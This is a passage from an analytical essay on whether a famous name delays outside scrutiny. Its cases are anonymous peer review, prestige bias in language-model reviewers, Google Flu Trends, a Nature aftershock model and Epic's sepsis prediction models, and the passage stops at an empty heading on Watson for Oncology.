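Only 22 percent of submissions under the new policy were anonymous. The researchers measured prestige by the first author's citations. Even in the most-cited group, which had the most to lose, 19 percent of authors left their names off. The table shows the policy's estimated effect on all authors in each group, whether or not they chose anonymity.

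| First author's citations | Change in favourable reviews | Change in acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 points | +5.6 points |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 points | −4.6 points |
| More than 100 | −1.0 points (not significant) | −2.2 points (not significant) |

Offering anonymity thus made little difference to the best-known authors, partly because most authors kept their names on. Among those who removed their names, Smirnova and colleagues estimated that uncited authors gained 9 points in favourable reviews and 19 points in acceptances. This estimate assumes that the policy affected reviews only through anonymity. Editors could see the names throughout, so the researchers checked this assumption by looking at editors' initial decisions on whether to send papers to reviewers. Those decisions didn't change significantly.

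The study doesn't record whether the papers contained errors. If reviewers who couldn't see the names judged more accurately, the journals had previously been too lenient with some established authors. But the extra acceptances for uncited authors could have included some faulty papers.

Voluntary anonymity is also weak because the authors whom reviewers trust most have the least reason to choose it. McGillivray and De Ranieri (2018), in *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model*, examined 128,454 manuscripts at 25 journals that offered a choice. According to Smirnova and colleagues, authors chose double-blind review for about 12 percent of the manuscripts, with rates of 4 percent at the most prestigious institutions and 13 percent at the least prestigious. If this continues, reviewers may start to treat a missing name as a sign that the author is unknown.

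Compulsory anonymity avoids that problem but takes work to enforce. At IOP journals that required it, about half of the manuscripts still contained clues to the authors' identity, and the publisher estimated that full enforcement would take editors another 1,878 hours a year. Reviewers can often guess anyway. *Peer review practices by medical imaging journals* cites a survey in which reviewers for a neuroradiology journal correctly identified who had written anonymous papers 90 percent of the time. In a large trial at the *British Medical Journal*, according to PLOS Blogs, 42 percent of reviewers did so. Better-known research groups are probably easier to recognize, so anonymity may fail most often for the most prestigious authors.

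Hiding the author's name could also leave a journal with fewer reviewers, since more people agreed to review when the invitation named Smith than when it was anonymous. This may matter only for very famous authors. When the Finnish Medical Journal switched to double-blind review, the share of invitations that produced a report fell only from 67 to 66 percent, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*.

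There is little evidence that hiding authors' names makes reviews more thorough. In one medical trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, hiding names raised the average quality of reviews from 3.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, but the pooled results of medical trials show no clear improvement. Anonymity seems better at making reviewers treat authors equally than at exposing errors. A journal that wants to find more errors probably needs to give reviewers the data and code, more time, or a specific list of things to check.

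### AI models as reviewers

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now help write and check many reviews. They are trained on text that often praises famous institutions, so they might favour those institutions too. This is easier to test in models than in people, because a researcher can submit the same paper thousands of times under different names without earlier submissions affecting later ones.

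In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They attributed each paper in turn to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, then compared the ratings. Depending on the model, about 65 to 97 percent of comparisons were ties. When the ratings differed, all nine models more often favoured the highly ranked university. One model wrote in a review: "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." The gap was widest for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. On papers that the conference had rejected, it gave the higher rating to the highly ranked university in 27 percent of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 8 percent.

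A model may give a paper the same whole-number rating under both names but still have been closer to giving a higher one under the famous name. To detect this, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. For Ministral 8B, a small model, the final ratings of accepted papers tied 94 percent of the time, but this average favoured the highly ranked university in 69 percent of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27 percent. These percentages count differences as small as a hundredth of a point, so they show a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one.

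In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 402,500 responses from one OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and found that an author's university had small effects on how it judged papers. They gave it ten papers from a leading journal and attributed them to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities got quality scores about 1 percent lower when the model acted as an editor and 0.6 percent lower when it acted as a reviewer. As a reviewer, it recommended rejecting 7.2 percent of them, compared with 6.7 percent of those attributed to Harvard or Stanford, a difference that was barely statistically significant. There was no detectable difference in how often it rejected papers without review as an editor. It made slightly more comments on papers attributed to the less prestigious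 universities, which might indicate closer scrutiny, but the difference could easily be chance. All ten papers had already passed peer review, so few were near the line between acceptance and rejection, where a small change in score could matter more.

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four models on economics papers. Three rated the same papers higher under the names of prominent male economists than with no name. According to the abstract, the same three favoured elite institutions, but according to the introduction, all four did.

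These three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, most of them small. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so the results may not apply to today's models. The studies also measured ratings rather than the detection of known errors, so, like Huber's experiment, they can't show whether a famous name makes a model miss a fault.

Removing the names from a paper doesn't always hide its authorship from a model. After Howell and colleagues did this, GPT-4o mini could still identify who had written six of the ten papers. The model had probably learned about the work from earlier drafts or press coverage. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognizing the authors.

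Experiments on peer review are only indirect evidence of how people treat an AI system that carries a famous developer's name. Journals ask reviewers to look for faults, whereas people using an AI system usually want an answer and may not look for faults. A direct experiment would show people the same answers under the name of a leading AI lab, the name of an unknown company or no name, with errors planted in some of the answers. It should record both how much people trust the answers and how many errors they catch, because Okike's reviewers became more favourable without a measurable change in what they found. The errors should also be easier to spot than Okike's, so that people catch enough of them for a difference to show.

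## Forecasting tools: what outsiders could and could not rerun

Google published its flu estimates every week but never the search terms behind them. A team from Harvard and Google that forecast earthquake aftershocks put its data and code online. Outsiders found weaknesses in both tools, so comparing them helps separate the effect of withheld materials from the effect of a famous name.

### How Google Flu Trends worked

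The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports on the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat) and publishes the figures one to two weeks later. Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the same share within about a day, reasoning that people who fall ill search for symptoms and remedies.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain the method. They counted weekly searches for the 50 million most common search terms in the United States. For each term, in each of nine regions, they fitted the equation

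logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + ε,

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use the term, ε is the error and logit(x) means ln(x/(1 − x)). This took 450 million fits. They ranked the terms by how well the resulting estimates matched official figures for weeks left out of the fit, and added the best 45 together to make a single Q. Finally, they fitted the equation again to 128 weeks of data from all nine regions, or 1,152 points.

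With 50 million terms and only 1,152 data points, some terms will match by coincidence. If one unrelated term in a million happened to follow flu in every region, there would be 50, more than the model used. The points also aren't independent, since they cover only four winters and flu rises every winter nationwide. Searches about high school basketball made the top 100 because the sport has the same season. The 81st term was "oscar nominations", and adding it made the estimates much worse. The 45 terms Google kept all seemed related to flu, but people may search for "symptoms of bronchitis" every winter, even when there is little flu.

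The developers then ran a proper test of the model on 42 later weeks of data that they hadn't used to build it. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, but the test covered only one ordinary flu season. Ginsberg and colleagues also wrote that the system wasn't meant to replace traditional surveillance, and that panic during a pandemic could inflate its estimates.

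### Two failures

A new strain of flu reached the United States in spring 2009, and Google Flu Trends missed it. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that the correlation between the tool's estimates and official figures fell to 0.29 during the first wave. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, calculated that the tool registered only 3 percent of the wave's extra illness. Its developers had warned that it might overestimate illness, but here it underestimated it. People searched less than expected for complications such as pneumonia, and terms naming complications made up 42 percent of the searches in the model.

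Google released a revised model on 24 September 2009. It had about 160 terms, only 11 of them from the original model, and Google had fitted it to data that included the first months of the pandemic. According to Olson and colleagues, Google also replaced its historical estimates with the new model's estimates for the same period. The new estimates captured 94 percent of the first wave's extra illness. Anyone unaware of the replacement would have seen a close match for a wave that the live tool had missed.

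Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, published their assessment on 19 August 2011. They wrote that the revised model gave them "added confidence" in future estimates. Starting two days later, the tool's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the 2011–12 season they overshot by more than 50 percent. The overestimates were worse the next winter, when Google's estimate peaked at 10.6 percent of doctor visits and the official figure peaked at 6.1 percent, according to Olson and colleagues. Google's peak also came three weeks late, as *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes, so the gap in a single week could be larger than the gap between the peaks. The problem became widely known in February 2013, when *Nature* reported that Google's estimates were more than double the official figures.

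*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* followed the best-known study of these errors, which the same team had published in *Science* in March 2014. The *Science* study found that Google's weekly estimates were off by an average of 0.486 percentage points. A projection from older official figures, adjusted for the time of year, was off by 0.311 points, and a model that combined the two was off by 0.232. Someone with no access to Google's data could therefore have cut the error by more than a third, but adding Google's estimates to the official figures reduced it further.

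### What Google withheld

Ginsberg and colleagues listed only the topics of the 45 search terms, such as complications (11 terms) and cold and flu remedies (8). Cook and colleagues gave a few examples, including "robitussin" and the misspelling "pnumonia". Google Correlate, a public service, found searches that matched a given series of figures, but it worked only with national data, and the developers had used regional data. It also didn't return any of the example terms they had published.

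Without the search terms, outsiders couldn't establish why the estimates were too high. The *Science* study pointed to changes in Google's search engine as a possible cause. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 it announced that it was returning possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms. Either change could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in illness, and the first came about two months before the long run of overestimates. Testing this would require weekly counts for each term in the model, which only Google had, to see which terms rose after each change.

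Outsiders could still find out that the estimates were wrong without knowing the terms, because Google and the CDC both published their figures and anyone could compare them in a spreadsheet. Other researchers used the public files early on. In *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) repeated Google's test for the 2007–08 season and got the same correlation of 0.97. They also compared the estimates with laboratory tests for the flu virus over five seasons. Google's estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with these tests, compared with 0.85 for the CDC's figures for flu-like illness. They downloaded Google's estimates on 11 June 2009, while the tool was missing the pandemic, but they had chosen to end their study in May 2008 to leave the pandemic out. Their paper appeared almost two years after the download.

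### Why public evidence changed so little

In 2010 Goel and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that Google Flu Trends was not much more accurate than a fairly simple projection from official figures, which typically arrived two weeks late. This should have made people doubt that the tool was useful, but it didn't show that the tool had failed. Google had promised estimates that closely matched the official figures, and a tool can do that without being much better than a simple projection. The long run of overestimates hadn't started yet.

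Correlation, the usual measure of accuracy, did not reveal the overestimation when it started. If the official figures for four weeks are 1, 2, 4 and 6 percent and a tool estimates 2, 4, 8 and 12 percent, every estimate is double the official figure, but the correlation is a perfect 1. Olson and colleagues found that Google's national flu estimates still accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the official figures in 2011–12 and 90 percent in 2012–13. Anyone who repeated the developers' original test in those years would have found little sign of a problem.

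Outsiders also had little to gain from checking. A health department that doubted Google's estimate could wait for the official figure, which arrived within two weeks. The CDC was well placed to notice the errors and had received weekly estimates from the developers in 2007–08, but it was not entirely an outsider because its staff had helped write both Google papers.

Google's reputation may have mattered too. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an extract from a book by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, describes the fanfare in media around the world at the launch and quotes Chris Anderson, the editor-in-chief of *Wired*, asking, "What can science learn from Google?" Such admiration could easily have made people less suspicious, but its effect is hard to separate from that of a general liking for complicated methods. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) recall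 in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that two researchers showed in 1979 that simple models had out-predicted complex ones in 111 data sets, and that the published comments expressed disbelief. A complicated model from an unknown company would have benefited from the same attitude.

Google Flu Trends also got much of its scrutiny because it was famous. Several independent groups examined its record, and *Nature* covered its errors as news. If an unknown company's flu tool had made the same errors, outsiders might never have published a test of it. None of these studies compares how long outsiders took to find faults in famous and obscure flu tools, so they can't show that Google's name caused a delay.

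### Whether the search data was useless

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's flu predictions with a rule that predicts this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will be the same as last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google's predictions by 0.38. The rule uses one number and has no parameters to fit. It also adapted quickly to the 2009 pandemic because it didn't assume that flu comes in winter.

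Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, object that most earlier comparisons were unfair to Google. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, so a forecaster working mid-season has only provisional ones. Most earlier studies had used the final figures, which makes any method based on official data look better than it would have been at the time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reran their test with the provisional figures for the weeks that had them. The gap narrowed, but the simple rule's error, which rose to 0.27, was still lower than Google's 0.42.

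Kandula and Shaman make a stronger case for using the search data as one input to a forecast. They trained a model to correct Google's estimates using recent official figures and Google's own recent estimates. This reduced the average squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13. Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts of the next one to four weeks in all but two of the regions studied. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* likewise found that adding Google's data to past official figures reduced the average error by 16 to 53 percent, depending on how much past data the model used.

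These results fit the success of the simple rule. Google's estimates contained useful information, but people who relied on them alone would usually have done better with last week's official figure. The corrections didn't require the secret search terms, so an outsider could have made a similar one during the bad winter of 2012–13 by saving both sets of public figures each week.

### The aftershock model

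On 30 August 2018 *Nature* published a paper by Phoebe DeVries, Brendan Meade and two co-authors on predicting where aftershocks will occur. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard scientists probe aftershocks with AI* (2018), Meade said that seismologists already had laws for when earthquakes would happen and how big they would be, and that the team was now working on where they would happen.

The team divided the area around each of 199 large earthquakes into cells and calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress in each cell. A neural network, a type of model that learns from examples, used these changes to estimate each cell's chance of at least one aftershock. The network had six layers of 50 units each and 13,451 adjustable parameters. Its AUC on earthquakes held back for testing was 0.849, against 0.583 for the standard method, which predicts aftershocks from a single measure of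 stress. *Nature*'s own news story was headlined "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

The researchers posted their code for training and testing the network on GitHub, and critics were able to use their data. Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, reanalysed the work and described two problems in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019). He thought a much simpler model would have done as well, and he found signs of data leakage, which occurs when information from the test data gets into a model's training and makes its score too high. Leakage is a common mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan found that it affected 294 papers in 17 fields in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023).

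Shah's main warning sign was that the network scored much better on the test data than on its training data, when models usually do worse on test data. This is not conclusive, because the test earthquakes may just have been easier to predict.

Arnaud Mignan, an earthquake researcher at ETH Zurich, was independently examining the same paper. In *Forecasting aftershocks* (2019), he recalls reading it in late 2018 and wondering why forecasting aftershocks would need six layers when two are enough to recognize handwritten digits. The network also took only 12 numbers for each cell, six of which were the other six with a minus sign. Mignan tried smaller networks and soon matched the original score. He and his colleague Marco Broccardo then reduced the network to a single unit, which is the same as logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

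One version of their model uses only the distance r from the cell to the fault that ruptured and the average distance d that the fault slipped. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, give the chance of an aftershock as

Pr = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ − β₁ log r + β₂ log d)).

With natural logarithms, the odds of an aftershock are proportional to d^β₂ / r^β₁. If β₁ were 2, doubling the distance r would divide the odds by four. This agrees with seismologists' decades-old observation that aftershocks become less common farther from the fault. The model has two inputs and three parameters, including the constant β₀. Another version uses a single measure of stress and has two parameters. Both had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.86.

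Meade replied that a simpler model's ability to closely approximate the network was "a core result of our paper", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). The paper's abstract, reproduced on FAS Research Computing's *Deep learning of aftershock patterns*, supports him. It says that each of three simple measures of stress explained more than 98 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. But the headline comparison was with a method that scored 0.583, which made the neural network look like the source of the improvement, when a comparison with distance and slip would have shown no improvement.

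The accuracy figure held up better than the case for using a neural network. A model with two or three parameters scored just as well on data from the same earthquakes, and it can't memorize leaked test data the way a network with 13,451 parameters can. Any leakage therefore probably added little to the network's score. The paper's fault was mainly that it lacked a comparison with a simpler model. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether readers took the paper as a recommendation of neural networks or a description of earthquakes.

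### What *Nature* did

Shah emailed DeVries about his concerns and got no answer, although they had corresponded before. He then submitted his criticism to *Nature*.

| Date | Event | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2018 | *Nature* publishes the paper | – |
| January 2019 | *Nature* tells Shah it sees no need for a correction | 4 to 5 months |
| 20 January 2019 | Mignan posts a video showing that smaller networks do as well | Under 5 months |
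| 23 June 2019 | Shah publishes his criticism, code and correspondence | 10 months |
| October 2019 | *Nature* publishes Mignan and Broccardo's comment with Meade's reply | 13 months |

*Nature* told Shah that the authors were mainly interested in what machine learning could reveal about the natural world, not in the details of the algorithm. According to Synced, DeVries and Meade went further in their own response, writing "We are earthquake scientists" and saying that Shah's concerns had no scientific basis. This comes close to asking for deference, since Shah didn't need to be a seismologist to object to how the team had tested its model.

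Nine months later, *Nature* did publish criticism by two earthquake specialists, Mignan and Broccardo. Their credentials may have mattered to the journal, which would be an effect of the critics' prestige. But they also offered a simpler model that was easy to verify and made physical sense, whereas Shah alleged errors that the authors denied. Two submissions are too few to show which difference mattered. The cases of retracted and disputed research address how journals treat critics more generally.

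Less publicized work on earthquakes seems to have escaped criticism for longer. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 papers from 1994 to 2019 that used neural networks to predict earthquakes. Nearly all claimed success, but only 47 percent compared the network with any other method. A network published in 2007 got a perfect score for earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above, on a test that included only two. When Mignan and Broccardo ran a basic statistical model on sets of ten simulated cases, its scores ranged from below zero, which is worse than useless, to perfect, so the 2007 result could have been luck. Their warning came 12 years after that result, whereas critics reran the *Nature* paper within five months. Someone may have raised the same doubt earlier, and the *Nature* paper was easier to check because its code was online. Still, the contrast suggests that fame can speed up scrutiny when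 outsiders have the materials they need.

### Missing materials and missing action

Google's secrecy left the cause of the overestimates unsettled. It also limited how much outsiders could improve the model, since they could adjust its estimates but couldn't remove the terms that had stopped working. Google revised the model in 2013 and 2014, then closed the service in 2015 without giving a reason. Kandula and Shaman found that the final version was not a marked improvement.

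The figures needed to detect the overestimates were public throughout, so secrecy can't explain why the errors took 18 months to become widely known. People either didn't compare the estimates with the official figures or compared them in a way that hid the size of the errors. A scheduled comparison of average errors, with the previous week's official figure as a benchmark, would have revealed the problem during the first winter.

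The CDC's records also caused a delay, this time to Google's disadvantage. Kandula and Shaman could make their fairer comparison only after an archive of the provisional figures became available, several years after the service closed.

For the aftershock paper, missing materials caused little or no delay. Shah and Mignan both had what they needed within months, and most of the remaining time passed after *Nature* had received Shah's criticism. The shared code let critics rerun the work quickly, but it gave nobody at the journal a reason to act on their findings.

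## Clinical algorithms: adoption before independent testing

Unlike critics of Google Flu Trends, hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model had the data they needed to test it. The model ran inside their own records systems, and they knew which patients had later developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Even so, about three years passed between the model's release in 2018 and the first published independent test.

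### How the model reached hospitals

Epic Systems sells medical records software. In 2021, 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built its sepsis prediction model with data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model, a form of logistic regression, gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital sets a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a score reaches it.

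By June 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used its sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model was easy to adopt because it came with software they already had and Epic didn't charge for it. Epic also paid some health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to an investigation by the medical news site STAT, summarized in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model or one of their own.

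Epic's information sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. No journal had reviewed the sheet, and Epic shared it only with customers.

### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh, a professor at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the university's hospitals. According to Healthcare Innovation, the role made him curious about companies that disclosed little about how their tools worked. His health system had a licence for the sepsis model. Testing it was close to being part of his job, while most others who could have tested it would have had to volunteer.

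*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in June 2021, examined 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019 and found that the model had an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18 percent of all hospitalizations but only 33 percent of those with sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
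| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis or later developed it. The table counts each hospitalization once, even if the score crossed the threshold several times. If staff reassessed patients at every crossing, they would need 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

The model was supposed to help most with patients whom doctors would otherwise have treated late. Among the 66 septic patients, about 22 didn't get antibiotics within three hours of sepsis onset. The model flagged about 5 of them, or 21 percent. It also flagged 17 percent of the patients who never had sepsis, so it was only slightly better than chance at finding the patients who most needed it. It flagged 38 hospitalizations for each late-treated patient it found.

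### Epic's reply

According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration". A low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, the 5 per 1,000 mentioned above.

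Hospitals do have to choose a threshold that suits their staff, but that choice can't explain the low AUC, because AUC is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more septic patients than the 44 in the table. Michigan's hospitals used the tested threshold for their own alerts, and it was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

The disagreement about what counts as sepsis matters more. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over "the onset and timing of sepsis". But he objected that Epic had built the model to predict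 whether and when clinicians would recognize sepsis, even though they often miss it.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the timing matters by changing only which of the model's scores they counted for 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan.

| Scores counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
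|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, the patient's score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at two o'clock. The alert at 12:15 counts as an early warning in the second row of the table, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. In about 85 percent of the septic hospitalizations, signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. When Kamran and colleagues excluded scores from after the first signs of treatment, 5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. The earliest scores also rest on less data, which may explain part of the fall.

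Epic's figures could therefore have been accurate for the task it had set but still have misled a hospital that wanted an early warning. An administrator who read "0.76 to 0.83" on the information sheet would have needed to ask up to what point in a patient's stay Epic had counted the model's predictions. This kind of fault is easy to overlook because someone who repeated Epic's calculation exactly might well have got the same answer.

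### Poor predictions and useful alerts

A model that ranks patients badly may still improve their care if its alerts make staff act sooner. *Epic's sepsis model has conflicting results* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland that randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without Epic's warnings. The warnings were associated with faster antibiotics. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis deaths fell by 22 percent at Prisma Health in South Carolina after it started using the model.

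*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found similarly mixed results for another company-built model, used for children in emergency departments. The model was less accurate than the company had reported, but children with sepsis got their first dose of fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the hospitals introduced it. The study compared periods before and after the change, so something else could have sped up treatment.

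These results may also have made hospitals slower to doubt the sepsis model. If treatment improves after a hospital installs a tool, managers have little reason to ask whether the improvement came from the tool's predictions or from the extra attention to sepsis that came with it.

### Other hospitals and other Epic models

The model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12 percent of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where 4 to 5 percent did. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

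The nine figures come from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), from the New York hospital group Northwell Health. It combined 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares Epic's AUCs with the combined results for the five tools that had more than one outside study.

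| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Outside AUC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The deterioration tool performed almost exactly as well as Epic said, and the readmission tool's shortfall was smaller than the usual drop on new patients. The other three fell short by more than 0.1. All five were Epic's, so a hospital that judged them by the company's reputation could not have told the reliable figures from the unreliable ones.

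The combined figure for sepsis rests on less independent evidence than the number of patients suggests. Two of the three studies come from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods, so they must share many patients, and the third is the study of the nine-hospital network. Patel and colleagues also warn that unfavourable results may be less likely to be published, which would make the tools look better than they are. For a well-known company's product, unfavourable results could instead be more likely to be published, because its failures attract attention. The results also varied so much between sites that an average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

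Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic added that its current sepsis model had since undergone independent validation at four health systems.

### The revised model

Epic released the second version in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan paper. It uses a different method, combining many small decision trees, and defines sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes. Each hospital can also retrain it on its own patients' data.

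Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The AUCs were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The second version performed better than the first at every site, and its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians appeared to recognize sepsis. Singh and other critics of the first version co-wrote the paper, which makes the favourable result more convincing.

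It still produces many false alarms. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters would involve sepsis. With a threshold that catches 60 percent of septic patients, the model would flag about 25 of them, along with 163 patients without sepsis. In the earlier table, the first version flagged about the same number of patients but caught only a third of the septic ones, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic says the scores are unreliable then. These patients accounted for 30 percent of septic encounters at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of septic encounters there, not 60.

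*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Before deciding whether to use the model, the group stored its scores for almost six months without showing them to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

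The mix of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, few of whom had sepsis. These patients are easy to rank below septic ones, so including them raises the AUC. Among people admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the definition Epic had used for training was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found another large gap in 31,951 hospitalizations. The second version had an AUC of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score before sepsis, but only 0.62 when judged by every score separately. The first figure suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the second is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on the latest score. A developer can honestly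 report either, so an external validation needs to specify the definition of sepsis, the patients, the cut-off time and the way of combining scores before it can be compared with the developer's claim.

Many organizations kept using the old model after Epic released a better one. Epic told researchers that 125 organizations were using the first version in May 2025 and 78 were using the second. In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan paper, over 100 organizations still used the first.

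### What delayed the first test

The best-supported reasons for adoption are convenience and money. The Michigan researchers blamed loose federal regulation and "ease of integration" with the records software. Hospitals could switch the model on without buying anything, and no regulator required Epic to publish an outside test first.

Secrecy kept out researchers who weren't Epic customers, but it explains the customers' silence less well. Hospitals had the model's scores, and Epic said that administrators could see its full formula and inputs. Researchers on the later Michigan study "only had to pull the data and perform their analysis", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). They still had to work out which patients had sepsis and when it began, which takes skilled staff. Contracts evidently didn't prevent Michigan from publishing,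 though other customers may have had different terms or worried about their relationship with a company they depended on.

Some hospitals had noticed problems, but others may not have heard about them. In July 2021, a month after the Michigan paper, STAT published comments from employees of several large health systems, who said the model routinely missed sepsis and set off false alarms. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

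The 170 customers resemble the onlookers in the volunteer's dilemma, but the nine-hospital study shows that one hospital's test results only partly apply to another. Each hospital therefore had its own reason to test the product, and waiting for others to do so made less sense than it would for a product that works equally well everywhere.

Epic's reputation for records software may have made hospitals less suspicious of its sepsis model, but no researcher has asked hospitals whether they skipped testing it because they trusted the company. A commentary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, partly attributes the model's adoption to a general belief that computers are smarter than people, which would have helped an unknown company too.

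The second version offers a rough comparison. By November 2022 the first version's failure was widely known, so hospitals and researchers had much more reason to doubt Epic's figures. If trust in Epic had been the main cause of the earlier delay, outside tests of the new version should have come much sooner. Yet Patel and colleagues found only one published external validation of it, from 2025, and the four-system study appeared in February 2026, more than three years after release. Retraining the model locally and collecting data on enough patients takes time, and Epic's general reputation may have survived the criticism. Still, the similar delay suggests that the resources needed for testing and the lack of any requirement to test mattered more than deference to Epic.

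### Watson for Oncology

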